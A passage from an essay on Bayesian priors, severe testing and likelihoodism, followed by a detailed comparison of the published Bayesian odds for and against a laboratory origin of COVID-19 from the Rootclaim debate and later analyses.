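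Matthews looks at the size of the effect and doesn't put a lump of probability on zero. He works out how narrow a sceptic's bell-curve prior, centred on zero, must be for zero to stay within the sceptic's 95% range after seeing the data. For z = 2, where the observed effect is 0.28, any standard deviation up to 0.70 is narrow enough. Someone with the widest of these priors was 95% sure that the effect was between −1.4 and 1.4, which is hardly sceptical about an effect as small as the one observed. For z = 3, where the observed effect is 0.42, the standard deviation must be 0.12 or less, so the sceptic must have been at least 95% sure that the effect was between −0.24 and 0.24.

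With this approach, the researcher doesn't have to defend a prior. Readers can judge whether the sceptic's prior is reasonable, and those who know the record of similar drugs can do so better.

### Giving the rival its best case

Political scientists who study a single case have few observations, and the strength of each is a matter of judgement. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, imagine a researcher who wants to know why an authoritarian leader came to power. Either elites helped the leader in order to stop a left-wing government, or the country's institutions were too weak. The researcher has twelve observations from interviews and archives. Nine, including a secret memo about the plan, point to the elites, and three point to the institutions.

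If the researcher judges that the memo is 50 times as probable under the elite explanation as under its rival, and that each of the other observations favours the explanation it supports by 5 to 1, the Bayes factor is 156,250. A colleague who puts these figures at 2 and 1.5 gets about 15, even though both agree that nine observations favour the elite explanation and three favour its rival.

López and colleagues therefore work from the count of observations, here nine for the elite explanation and three against. They take the elite explanation to mean that more than half of all the observations the researcher could have made would point to the elites, and the rival to mean that half or fewer would. The researcher spreads probability evenly over the shares above one half, which gives the count a probability of 0.147. If the researcher spreads probability evenly over the rival's shares too,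 the Bayes factor for the elite explanation is 20.67. In the worst case, the rival's share is exactly one half, the value that makes the count most probable under the rival, and the Bayes factor is 2.73. López and colleagues suggest setting the rival aside only if the Bayes factor is at least 20 with the even spread and more than 1 in the worst case.

This example barely passes, because the first figure would fall below 20 if the researcher was even 1% more likely to find a document pointing to the elites than one pointing to institutions. Counting the memo as ten observations raises the two figures to 2,337 and 143. The search would then have to be 2.33 times as likely to find a document pointing to the elites before the conclusion changed.

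López and colleagues take the worst case only for the rival's prior. They still spread probability over the elite explanation's shares, and they report that two other ways of weighting both sides give 7.35 and 28.08 instead of 20.67. They can't take the worst case for both explanations, because if the elite explanation meant that practically all the evidence should point to the elites, even one contrary document would bring the Bayes factor close to zero.

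### Sets of priors

Another way to avoid choosing a single prior is to use a range of them. Kyburg (1993), in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, describes two urns, one with a white ball and a black ball, the other with a white ball and two black ones. Someone picks an urn and draws a black ball. If the urns were equally likely to be picked, the probability that the ball came from the first urn is 3/7. If we know only that each urn had at least a 20% chance of being picked, we can apply Bayes' theorem to every prior from 20% to 80%, and the posterior for the first urn ranges from 16% to 75%.

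People who know nothing might want to allow every prior between 0 and 1. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin 2025) describes complete ignorance this way, which avoids the false precision that Norton objected to in the life-on-Sirius example. But then no evidence short of proof can narrow the range. Even with a likelihood ratio of a billion, a prior of one in a trillion gives a posterior of only 0.1%, and smaller priors give smaller posteriors.

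Limiting how strong the priors can be helps. The statistician Peter Walley proposed fixing the number of imaginary tosses that a prior counts as, say at two, and letting the share of heads among them be anything from 0 to 1. Before any real tosses, the probability of heads could be anything. After 7 heads in 10, it is between 58% and 75%, and after 700 in 1,000 it is between 69.9% and 70.1%. If we allowed any number of imaginary tosses, the range would never narrow. So someone using a set of priors can start out ignorant about the next toss and still learn, but only by deciding how quickly to learn.

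Martin argues that the problem is probability itself. He cites a 2019 theorem that, however we arrive at a probability distribution for a continuous unknown, it will often give high probability to some false hypothesis. Suppose two satellites are about to collide, and trackers can measure the gap between their paths with a typical error of 1,000 metres. A collision means a gap of under 20 metres. With a uniform prior, the probability of a collision can't exceed 1.6%, so the trackers will be at least 98% sure of a miss, whatever they measure.

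A Bayesian would answer that if gaps really are spread so widely, nearly all such pairs do miss, so the 98% figure is right on average. Martin wants a guarantee that holds for each hypothesis, including a collision, and gives up ordinary probabilities to get it.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that scientists don't need probabilities for hypotheses. On her view, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed the claim's faults if it had any. She uses probability to describe how often a method would go wrong.

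For Lovric's 50 observations, the average was 0.28. If the true effect were zero, an average at least that high would turn up only 2.3% of the time, so "the effect is above zero" passes with a severity of 97.7%. "The effect is above 0.2" has a severity of only 72%. In the trial with 5,000 patients, "above zero" has a similar severity, 97.5%, but a trial that large would almost certainly have produced a bigger average if the effect were 0.1 or more. "The effect is below 0.1" therefore has a severity of over 99.999%. This seems a sensible account of the Jeffreys–Lindley case, because it shows fairly good evidence of an effect and excellent evidence that the effect is tiny, without requiring anyone to choose a width for the prior.

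Mayo rejects likelihoodism too. She argues in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) that it fails as an account of evidence. We can always find a hypothesis that fits the data better than the null hypothesis, as with the trick deck, so finding one is a very weak test. Likelihoodists also hold that once we have the data, it doesn't matter what else might have happened. But if there is no effect, a researcher who checks the p-value after every observation and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 has about a 32% chance of "success" within 50 observations, not 5%. The likelihoods are the same as if the researcher had planned to stop there all along. In *Statistical “reforms” without philosophy are blind* (2015), Mayo says that this sort of practice is a problem in the case at hand as well as in the long run, because we can't say that the researcher did a good job of avoiding error in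 that case.

Bayesians have a good reply to the objection that a researcher can keep collecting data until the evidence looks strong. If the null hypothesis is exact and true, and the researcher chose the prior over effects in advance, the chance that the Bayes factor against the null ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher looks. This limit no longer holds if the researcher chooses the rival hypothesis after seeing the data.

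Critics, including Colin Howson, also object that a claim can pass a severe test and still be almost certainly false. Eve's test would have come back negative 95% of the time if she were healthy, so "Eve has the disease" passes with a severity of 95%, yet its probability is 0.2%. Mayo replies that the disease rate of 1 in 10,000 describes how often we'd get a sick person by picking people at random, and doesn't measure the evidence about Eve. Mayo may be right about what "evidence" means, but a doctor who ignored the rate would wrongly diagnose about 500 healthy people for every sick person.

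Mayo's position is stronger where there is no such rate. In the blog discussion *Continuing the discussion on truncation, Bayesian convergence and testing of priors*, she and several commenters argue that a prior over a fixed quantity can't be tested, because there is only one true value, which is like having a sample of one. A Bayesian commenter answers that a prior is part of a model and we can change it if the model does badly. Mayo objects that when a prediction fails, we can't easily tell whether the prior or the rest of the model is at fault, and that changing either to fit the data is unreliable.

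Severe testing also leaves some need for background judgement. A follower of Mayo can say that the OPERA team's neutrino measurement wasn't a severe test, because a hidden fault could have produced the same result, and that relativity had already passed many severe tests. But physicists deciding how much effort to spend on checking cables and how much on new theories still needed some idea of how probable each explanation was.

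## Why did Bayesian analyses of the origin of COVID-19 disagree?

In December 2019, people in the Chinese city of Wuhan began falling ill with a new coronavirus. The first five confirmed patients were vendors at the Huanan seafood market, which also sold wild animals. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, one of the world's leading laboratories for research on bat coronaviruses, is in the same city. The virus could have passed to people from an animal (a natural or zoonotic origin) or leaked from the laboratory. Nobody has found an infected market animal, or a record showing that the laboratory had the virus before the outbreak. Several people have tried to settle the question with Bayes' theorem and have published their numbers, so we can see where they disagree.

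### The $100,000 debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that analyses disputed questions by multiplying likelihood ratios. He offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, including that the virus probably came from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no experience of formal debate, accepted the bet. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes the debate that followed.

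The two sides chose two judges and paid each $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The judges were Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who has worked on viruses. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. In each session, both sides presented their arguments and then answered questions from the judges and each other for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the genetics session.

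Both judges decided in favour of a natural origin, mainly by going through the arguments one by one, and each added a Bayesian calculation. Stansifer wasn't convinced that such a calculation was appropriate, but thought it fair to attempt one after criticising Rootclaim's. Van Treuren was relieved that his calculation agreed with his intuitive judgement. He thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because they move intuition into the choice of inputs, where it is harder to see.

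### Priors built from records

Every analyst built a prior from two yearly rates: how often a natural coronavirus pandemic starts in Wuhan, and how often a leak from the laboratory starts one.

Wilf and Miller assumed one serious natural coronavirus pandemic every 20 years, while Stansifer assumed one every 160 years. The record is too short to decide between these rates, since the last such pandemic before COVID-19 may have been in 1889. Van Treuren started from six new human coronaviruses in 20 years, or 0.3 a year, and multiplied by 5% to get one pandemic every 67 years. The calculation needed the chance that a new coronavirus causes a pandemic, but the 5% was the yearly rate of severe flu pandemics.

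Both debaters estimated the chance that a natural pandemic would start in Wuhan from the city's share of a larger population. Wilf used the urban population of East Asia and got 1.5%. Miller used the urban population of southern China and got 3%, though he later said the figure could be as high as 10% because Wuhan was a hub of the wildlife trade. Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* disputes the suggestion that the laboratory is in Wuhan because such viruses are common there, pointing out that it opened in 1956, didn't originally focus on coronaviruses, and got most of its samples from Yunnan, about a thousand miles away.

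Estimating the probability of a laboratory leak raises a reference class problem, because the answer depends on which laboratories' records are used. In American laboratories at the second-highest biosafety level, the historical rate of leaks is about 1 in 500 per year. Miller and Stansifer used 2%, which an earlier analysis had treated as the worst case. Wilf used 15%, partly because the Wuhan laboratory did some of its work under weaker precautions. Van Treuren thought 1% or 2% more realistic but used 5% to allow for uncertainty.

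Miller therefore puts the natural rate at 1/20 × 3%, or 0.15% a year. For the leak rate, he multiplies a 2% yearly chance of a leak by a one in three chance that a leak would start a pandemic, which gives 0.66% a year. His prior odds are therefore 4.4 to 1 in favour of a leak. Wilf's figures give a natural rate of 0.075% and a leak rate of 6%, so his prior odds are 80 to 1 in favour of a leak.

So even Miller's prior favours a leak, but only because these odds assume that the laboratory had the virus. Everyone then reduced them to allow for the chance that it didn't. In 2018 the laboratory had joined American researchers in a grant proposal called DEFUSE, which included plans to add furin cleavage sites to bat coronaviruses. A human enzyme cuts the spike protein at these sites, which helps the virus infect the airways. The application failed, and Miller argued that the American partners,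 not the laboratory, would have done the engineering. He also pointed out that the laboratory's published lists contained no virus close enough to turn into the one that causes COVID-19. Deigin replied that laboratories often have viruses they haven't published yet.

Analysts partly choose which facts to include in the prior and which to treat as evidence. Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID 19 SARS CoV 2* starts with a 78% probability that the virus passed naturally from animals to the public, and ends with 3.2% for that and 89% for the escape of an engineered virus. That starting probability needn't conflict with prior odds of 80 to 1 for a leak, because those odds already account for the outbreak starting in Wuhan and rest on the assumption that the laboratory had the virus.

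### The numbers side by side

Alexander put the numbers into a common form and added his own. In the table, each number in the rows below the prior odds multiplies the odds of a leak, so numbers above 1 favour a leak and numbers below 1 favour a natural origin.

| | Miller | Wilf | Stansifer | Van Treuren | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years between natural pandemics | 20 | 20 | 160 | 66 | 20 |
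| Chance that one starts in Wuhan | 3% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Yearly chance of a leak | 2% | 15% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Chance that a leak starts a pandemic | 33% | 40% | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| **Prior odds of a leak, if the laboratory had the virus** | 4.4 | 80 | 128 | 165 | 16 |
| Whether the laboratory would and could have made it | 1/1,000,000,000 | 1/5 | 1/330 | 1/2,000 | 1/6 |
| First known cases at the market | 1/4,000 | 1/2 | 1/2,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/500 |
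| Other evidence from the market | 1/33 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Two early lineages | 1/2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Features of the genome | 1/200 | 50 | 40 | 4 | 25 |
| Other evidence | 1/40 | 1/3 | 1/10 | 10 | 1/2 |
| **Final odds** | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for natural | 530 to 1 for a leak | 1,300 to 1 for natural | 285 to 1 for natural | 17 to 1 for natural |

The two lineages are early versions of the virus that differ by two mutations. All the known patients from the market had the version that is genetically further from bat viruses. Deigin took this to mean that the virus had been spreading and mutating elsewhere first. Miller thought that each version had come from a different animal at the market. The judges did not count this evidence for either side.

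The main genetic evidence is the furin cleavage site. None of the known close relatives of the virus has one, and it seems to have arrived in a single insertion of twelve genetic letters. A laboratory following the DEFUSE plan might have produced such an insertion. But the site is unusual, and virologists would have expected it to work poorly, so an engineer would have had little reason to choose it. Everyone in the table therefore counted the insertion as evidence for a leak, and all but Stansifer counted the site's odd form as evidence against one.

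Miller's final odds are not his real opinion. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 for a leak, to show where the evidence would lead without any allowance for human error. Miller responded with a slide in which he multiplied about twenty stages and ended at around 10²⁵ to 1 against a leak. Alexander later apologised for presenting Miller's extreme odds as though they were serious, and called them "100% trolling". Wilf had asked Alexander to use more moderate numbers for Rootclaim, but Miller hadn't asked for any changes.

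### Priors or likelihoods?

The next table compares everyone's final odds with Wilf's. The third column includes only the prior odds in bold above. The fourth also includes the row about whether the laboratory would and could have made the virus, because that is arguably part of the prior.

| | Final odds differ from Wilf's by a factor of | Due to the prior odds | Due to the prior odds and the laboratory's ability |
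|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 2.6 × 10²³ | 18 | 3.6 billion |
| Stansifer | 690,000 | None | 42 |
| Van Treuren | 150,000 | None | 190 |
| Alexander | 9,000 | 5 | 6 |

Swapping the prior odds among these five people never changes which side anyone favours. Both judges started with prior odds more favourable to a leak than Wilf's. If Wilf had used Miller's prior odds, he would still have ended at 29 to 1 for a leak. If Alexander had used van Treuren's, he would still have narrowly favoured a natural origin, at 1.6 to 1.

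If the laboratory's ability is counted as part of the prior, differences in the prior explain more of the disagreement. On a logarithmic scale, they then account for about a fifth of the gap between Wilf and Alexander, just over a quarter for Stansifer and a little under half for van Treuren. The rest comes from the likelihood ratios.

Bayesians who hope that evidence will override priors usually assume that people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Wilf and the judges saw the same evidence but multiplied their odds by very different amounts, so the evidence moved them further apart. More evidence would widen the gap if they continued to interpret it so differently. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published an updated analysis that gave a leak an even higher probability than before.

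### The market

Much of the disagreement comes from the location of the first known cases. Miller argued that if the virus had leaked, its first cluster could have appeared anywhere in the city. About 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so he put the chance of the first cases being found there at 1 in 10,000. If the virus came from an animal, he put the chance at about 40%, because 7 of the 17 shops in Wuhan that sold wildlife were at that market. On these estimates, the location of the first cases favors an animal origin by a factor of about 4,000.

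Wilf disputed both numbers. He thought the chance that a leaked virus would first appear at Wuhan's largest seafood market was at least 1%, because markets are crowded and have cold, wet surfaces on which the virus can survive. When China had almost no COVID-19, new outbreaks repeatedly appeared at seafood markets, such as Xinfadi in Beijing in 2020, and nobody thinks those viruses came from wildlife. He put the chance of a natural outbreak starting at the Wuhan market at under 10%, and later under 3%, because in the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003 the virus mostly reached people through restaurants and other food handlers.

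Miller replied that the Beijing outbreak began with imported frozen fish that carried the virus, whereas in December 2019 there was no earlier outbreak that infected fish could have come from. He added that cases at the Huanan market doubled about every three and a half days, the virus's normal rate, which doesn't suggest that the market was unusually good at spreading it. Alexander also found scientific papers from 2004 and 2006 that warned about new viruses emerging from such markets. These are good answers, but they don't show that the chance was as low as 1 in 10,000.

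The next table keeps everything else in each person's calculation and changes only the likelihood ratio for the first known cases.

| Chance of first cases at the market: after a leak, after a natural origin | Stansifer | Van Treuren | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own ratio | 1,300 to 1 for natural | 285 to 1 for natural | 17 to 1 for natural |
| 1%, 40% | 26 to 1 for natural | 11 to 1 for natural | 1.3 to 1 for natural |
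| 1%, 3% | 2 to 1 for natural | 1.2 to 1 for a leak | 10 to 1 for a leak |
| Wilf's ratio of 1/2 | 1.3 to 1 for natural | 1.8 to 1 for a leak | 15 to 1 for a leak |

If Wilf is right only about the first number, the judges' conclusions still hold by a wide margin. If he is right about both, the judges' odds should be close to even, and Alexander should favour a leak. Likewise, using van Treuren's ratio for the market in Wilf's calculation changes his odds from 530 to 1 for a leak to almost exactly even.

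### Wilf's complaint about extreme numbers

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that Rootclaim had deliberately avoided extreme numbers, while Miller had not. He thought that when the judges couldn't tell who was right, they ended up with some average of the two sides, which favoured Miller.

Wilf said he could have argued that the furin cleavage site had only a one in a million chance of arising naturally, but he used a likelihood ratio of about 20 to allow for mistakes in his reasoning. Multiplying that 20 by Miller's unadjusted 1/4,000 for the market favours a natural origin by 200 to 1. With both numbers unadjusted, the result would favour a leak by 250 to 1. Wilf is right that both sides must make the same kind of allowance for error.

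The judges seem to have sided with whichever argument convinced them on each point, rather than averaging the two sides' numbers. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between Wilf's and Miller's numbers for the first known cases is about 1/90. The judges gave 1/2,000 and 1/1,000, much closer to Miller's. For the genome, the midpoint is 1/2, and the judges gave 40 and 4, closer to Wilf's. The midpoint between the two sides' final odds is about a billion to 1 for a natural origin, far more extreme than either judge's answer.

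Wilf also argued that we should rarely see very strong evidence on both sides. If there is 10,000 to 1 evidence both for and against a leak, something extremely improbable has happened whether or not there was a leak, so a mistake in the analysis is more likely. Alexander accepted this and made some of his ratios less extreme. For the first known cases, he started at 1/10,000. He multiplied this by four because the market accounted for only part of Wuhan's contact with wildlife, then by five because Wilf disagreed so strongly, which gives the 1/500 in the table.

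Alexander's factor of five was a judgement about how much to trust his own reasoning, and Bayes' theorem does not determine it. His first calculation, which contained errors, gave a 99.999% probability of a natural origin. He had planned to ignore that result and keep his estimate at about 90%.

### Doubts about the method

In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19 using Spatiotemporal and Zoonotic Data* (2025), the economist Andrew Levin multiplied four Bayes factors in favour of a leak to get about 14,900 to 1. The factors were 2.3 for an outbreak in China, 20 for Wuhan within China, 27 for the pattern of early cases with no known link to the market, and 12 for the pattern among its vendors. The last two together favour a leak by 324 to 1, whereas the judges thought that the first cases at the market favoured a natural origin by at least 1,000 to 1.

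In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*, Gelman said that he didn't know whether Levin was right. He thought the likelihoods were a bigger problem than the priors, because someone has to choose which facts count as data, and because "lab leak" and "market leak" each cover several possibilities. A leaked virus could have been engineered or collected from a bat, and an animal could have infected someone at the market or far from it. The physicist Michael Weissman, who favours a leak, agreed in a comment and said that he therefore splits both hypotheses in his own analysis. He added that Levin's analysis applies only to the version in which the virus came from the market.

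Weissman also allows for uncertainty about the prior odds, including a small chance that they enormously favoured a natural origin. A reader pointed out that this chance accounted for most of the remaining probability of a natural origin. Ruling out prior odds beyond 100,000:1 for a natural origin would raise Weissman's final odds for a leak from 300:1 to 1,000:1. Weissman accepted that prior odds so extreme were unrealistic. This change to the prior alters the result about threefold, much less than the choice of likelihoods does in the other analyses.

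Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman were more hopeful about the method. In *Recasting the Debate on COVID-19 Origins in Bayesian Terms* (2022), they proposed keeping the prior odds, based on earlier epidemics, separate from the weight of the evidence about this virus, which they hoped would show where experts agree and disagree. The published numbers do show that the dispute is largely about a market and a laboratory's unpublished viruses, but they haven't resolved it.

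One person who followed the debate first put the probability of a leak at 65% to 80% and ended below 10%. This viewer thought Rootclaim's approach suits murder cases, which have a history to draw on, better than a messy one-time event. Murder cases can go wrong too, as the Sally Clark trial did, but the comparison seems right about the likelihoods as well as the priors. Investigators have seen many murders and can say how often an innocent suspect lacks an alibi, but nobody has a record of where leaked coronaviruses first appear in a city.

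Alexander suggested that Wilf test the method by training five people to use it and having them analyse the same question independently. If they reached similar odds, that would be some evidence that the method adds something to ordinary judgement. Even the judges and Alexander, who had no money on the outcome, reached odds that differed by a factor of 77.

### Assessments since the debate

Alexander moved from about even odds to 90% for a natural origin after watching the debate, and a panel of successful forecasters put the probability at 75%. Weissman, in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, argues that Alexander's Bayesian reasoning is badly mistaken. In January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. The French National Academy of Medicine reached no firm conclusion that April. Gelman's *Controversy over different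 estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025) quotes a World Health Organization report from the same year, which called a natural origin the "best supported hypothesis" on the available data but left the question open until more information arrives. Gelman was inclined to rely on that report because he couldn't judge the virology himself. In an August 2026 draft, Weissman argues that cases were already fairly widespread before the first ones linked to the market. This is a new analysis of the early cases, not a new kind of evidence, and Weissman says it counts against an origin at the market but not against natural origins in general.
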